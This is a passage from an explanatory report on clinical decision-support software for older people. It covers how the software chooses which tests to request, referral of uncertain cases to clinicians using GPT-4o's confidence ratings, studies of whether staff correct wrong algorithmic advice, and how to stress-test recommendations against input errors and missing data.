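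Researchers use the term active feature acquisition for choosing which facts to collect about a person when collecting them all would take too long. Many methods pick the test expected to shift the estimated probabilities most. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) gives an example with two blood tests. The chance of disease would be 65% after a high creatinine result and 22% after a normal one, compared with 45% after a low sodium result and 18% after a normal one. The method selects creatinine, and the clinician can override the choice.

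A large shift in probability does not always change the treatment decision. If doctors treat the disease when its probability is above 50%, only the creatinine test can lead to treatment. If they treat above 20%, every creatinine result leaves the probability above the threshold, and only a normal sodium result would change the plan. The method therefore needs the treatment threshold as well as the probabilities.

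*Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (2025) points out that looking only one question ahead can also fail, because some facts are informative only together. The woman with 6 known deficits needs 2 more to reach the cut-off, so no single answer can change her classification. A program that judged each question on its own would therefore stop too early.

Assessments also differ in the time and help they require. Asking whether a person can get up from a chair takes seconds, while a walking test needs space and someone to prevent a fall. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) describes its method for choosing measurements as a proof of concept that would need careful specification of costs, human oversight and a trial on new patients before real use.

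### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Software can also abstain by giving no recommendation and referring the case to a person. This is worthwhile only if the referred cases include a large share of those it would have gotten wrong.

Leng, He and colleagues (2025), in *A GPT-4o-powered framework for identifying cognitive impairment stages in electronic health records*, tested a language model that rated its own confidence. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, summarised 165,926 notes on 1,002 Medicare patients and classified each patient as unimpaired, mildly impaired or having dementia. Its classifications agreed closely with an expert physician's review (weighted kappa 0.95). It also detected impairment in 58 patients who had no diagnosis code for dementia, which suggests it is useful for finding people whose impairment the codes miss.

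The kappa of 0.95 applies to only 814 of the patients. The researchers had removed 90 borderline cases, which the expert had identified by reading the patients' records. These are the patients a clinic would most want a person to see. With them included in categories of their own, kappa was 0.91.

The researchers proposed sending uncertain cases to clinicians but did not test how this would affect accuracy or workload. A second task gives some indication of the effect. In it, GPT-4o rated the severity of dementia from specialists' notes on 769 memory-clinic patients and labelled its confidence as low, medium or high.

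| GPT-4o's confidence | Patients | Weighted kappa with the specialist's rating |
|---|---|---|
| High | 618 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 149 | 0.56 |
| Low | 2 | 0.40 |
| All | 769 | 0.83 |

If clinicians had taken over the 151 patients for whom the model reported low or medium confidence, they would have handled a fifth of the cases, and agreement (kappa) on the rest would have been 0.84 instead of 0.83. Kappa depends on the mix of patients, so this comparison may understate the benefit. Still, the model's mistakes on the high-confidence majority would have gone unchecked. Asking for a confidence rating may itself have helped slightly. The prompt that did so produced a higher kappa than two other prompts (0.79 and 0.80), though it also asked how many areas of function the notes covered. Newer models may rate their confidence more accurately, but a service would have to test that on its own patients.

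When a score's random error is known, distance from the cut-off is a better guide to which cases to pass on. On the scale with a cut-off of 60, random error puts about 9% of people on the wrong side, and nearly four-fifths of them score within 4.5 points of the cut-off. That band contains 22% of people, so abstaining within it would catch most random errors for about the same workload as in the GPT-4o example. It would miss people whose scores are badly wrong because of blank answers or a biased assessor.

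Referring a case to a clinician also achieves little if the clinician sees only the same score. The clinician needs to meet the patient, read the notes or ask the question missing from the assessment.

### Whether people correct wrong advice

The best evidence from everyday work comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A statistical model scores calls about suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to investigate. The tool gives no score when it has too little information, which happened for 7.5% of calls. It marks the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, which staff can decline only with a supervisor's approval. For a time, a technical fault gave the model wrong inputs, so staff saw some wrong scores.

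De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have given. Staff investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated calls they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Many of these corrections were therefore probably right.

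Experiments with doctors have been less encouraging. In a study described by *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

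Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. Those offered correct advice scored 84.9% on average, while those offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

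Because both groups had advice, the trial cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. But a simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, found that wrong advice made people less accurate than they were unaided. The same review reports that explaining the advice does not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

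People also reject or overlook good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Overriding the model at every disagreement would probably have made the final diagnoses worse on these cases. Overrides can also be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which judges making bail decisions overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

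The hotline staff may have done better because they could still hear the call and read the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong, and because they had learnt to make these decisions before the tool existed. The radiologists also had the original images, so access to the evidence is not enough. An early run of correct suggestions may have led them to stop checking. Staff who have only ever worked with a score may be similarly prone to trust it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this as an open question.

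This favours letting someone override the software if they have met the older person and can name a fact it lacks. In the Australian dispute, that would usually be the assessor. The service should record each override and later check what happened to the person, because the bail research gives reason to worry about who benefits from overrides.

### Testing the software with errors and gaps

Before launch, a service can test how much errors and gaps in its inputs would change its recommendations. It takes several hundred completed assessments, adds errors of a realistic size, reruns the software, and counts how many recommendations change. It then repeats the test with some answers removed, and again with every score from one simulated assessor shifted in the same direction. If the software uses a language model, the service should first run the unchanged assessments several times, because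 some recommendations will vary between runs even with identical inputs.

The service should report missed and unneeded referrals separately, because the total number of changed recommendations can hide a high failure rate among people who need a referral. Suppose 1,000 people have error-free scores on the scale used above, and the 132 who score 60 or more need a referral. Adding random error with a standard error of 4.5 points changes about 87 recommendations (9%). About 57 people gain a referral they do not need, and about 30 of the 132 who need one (23%) lose it. The service should also report the results separately for groups such as people with dementia, people with little schooling and people assessed by phone.

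Adding errors to real assessments shows how sensitive the software is to them, but overstates how noisy its inputs will be, because real assessments already contain errors. Assessing some people twice and comparing the two recommendations avoids this problem, although some people's health may change between visits.

Deleting predictors at random, as Berkelmans and colleagues did, is a good way to find the one item that must never be missing, but realistic gaps are harder to create. In geriatric assessment, the sickest people have the most gaps, so deleting answers from healthier people's complete records will make the software look safer than it is. The service could instead visit a sample of people with incomplete assessments, obtain the missing answers, and check how many recommendations change.

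The test must also handle missing data in the same way as the software will in use. In simulations and in the records of 6,600 lung-surgery patients, Tsvetanova and colleagues found that the usual mixtures of methods gave misleading estimates of a model's accuracy. QRISK, a widely used model that estimates the risk of heart disease and stroke, has this kind of mismatch. It was built with multiple imputation that used the outcome, but in practice it fills gaps with average or most common values. Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that, ideally, there would be two models in such cases, one for complete records and one for incomplete ones.

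*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023) explains the TRIPOD-Cluster guideline for studies that combine data from several hospitals or other groups. One item asks researchers to describe how they handled missing data, so a buyer can check whether the software uses the same method. A developer could satisfy this item without showing how many recommendations change when a clinic leaves the walking test blank. A service that wants this figure should ask for it in the contract or measure it independently.
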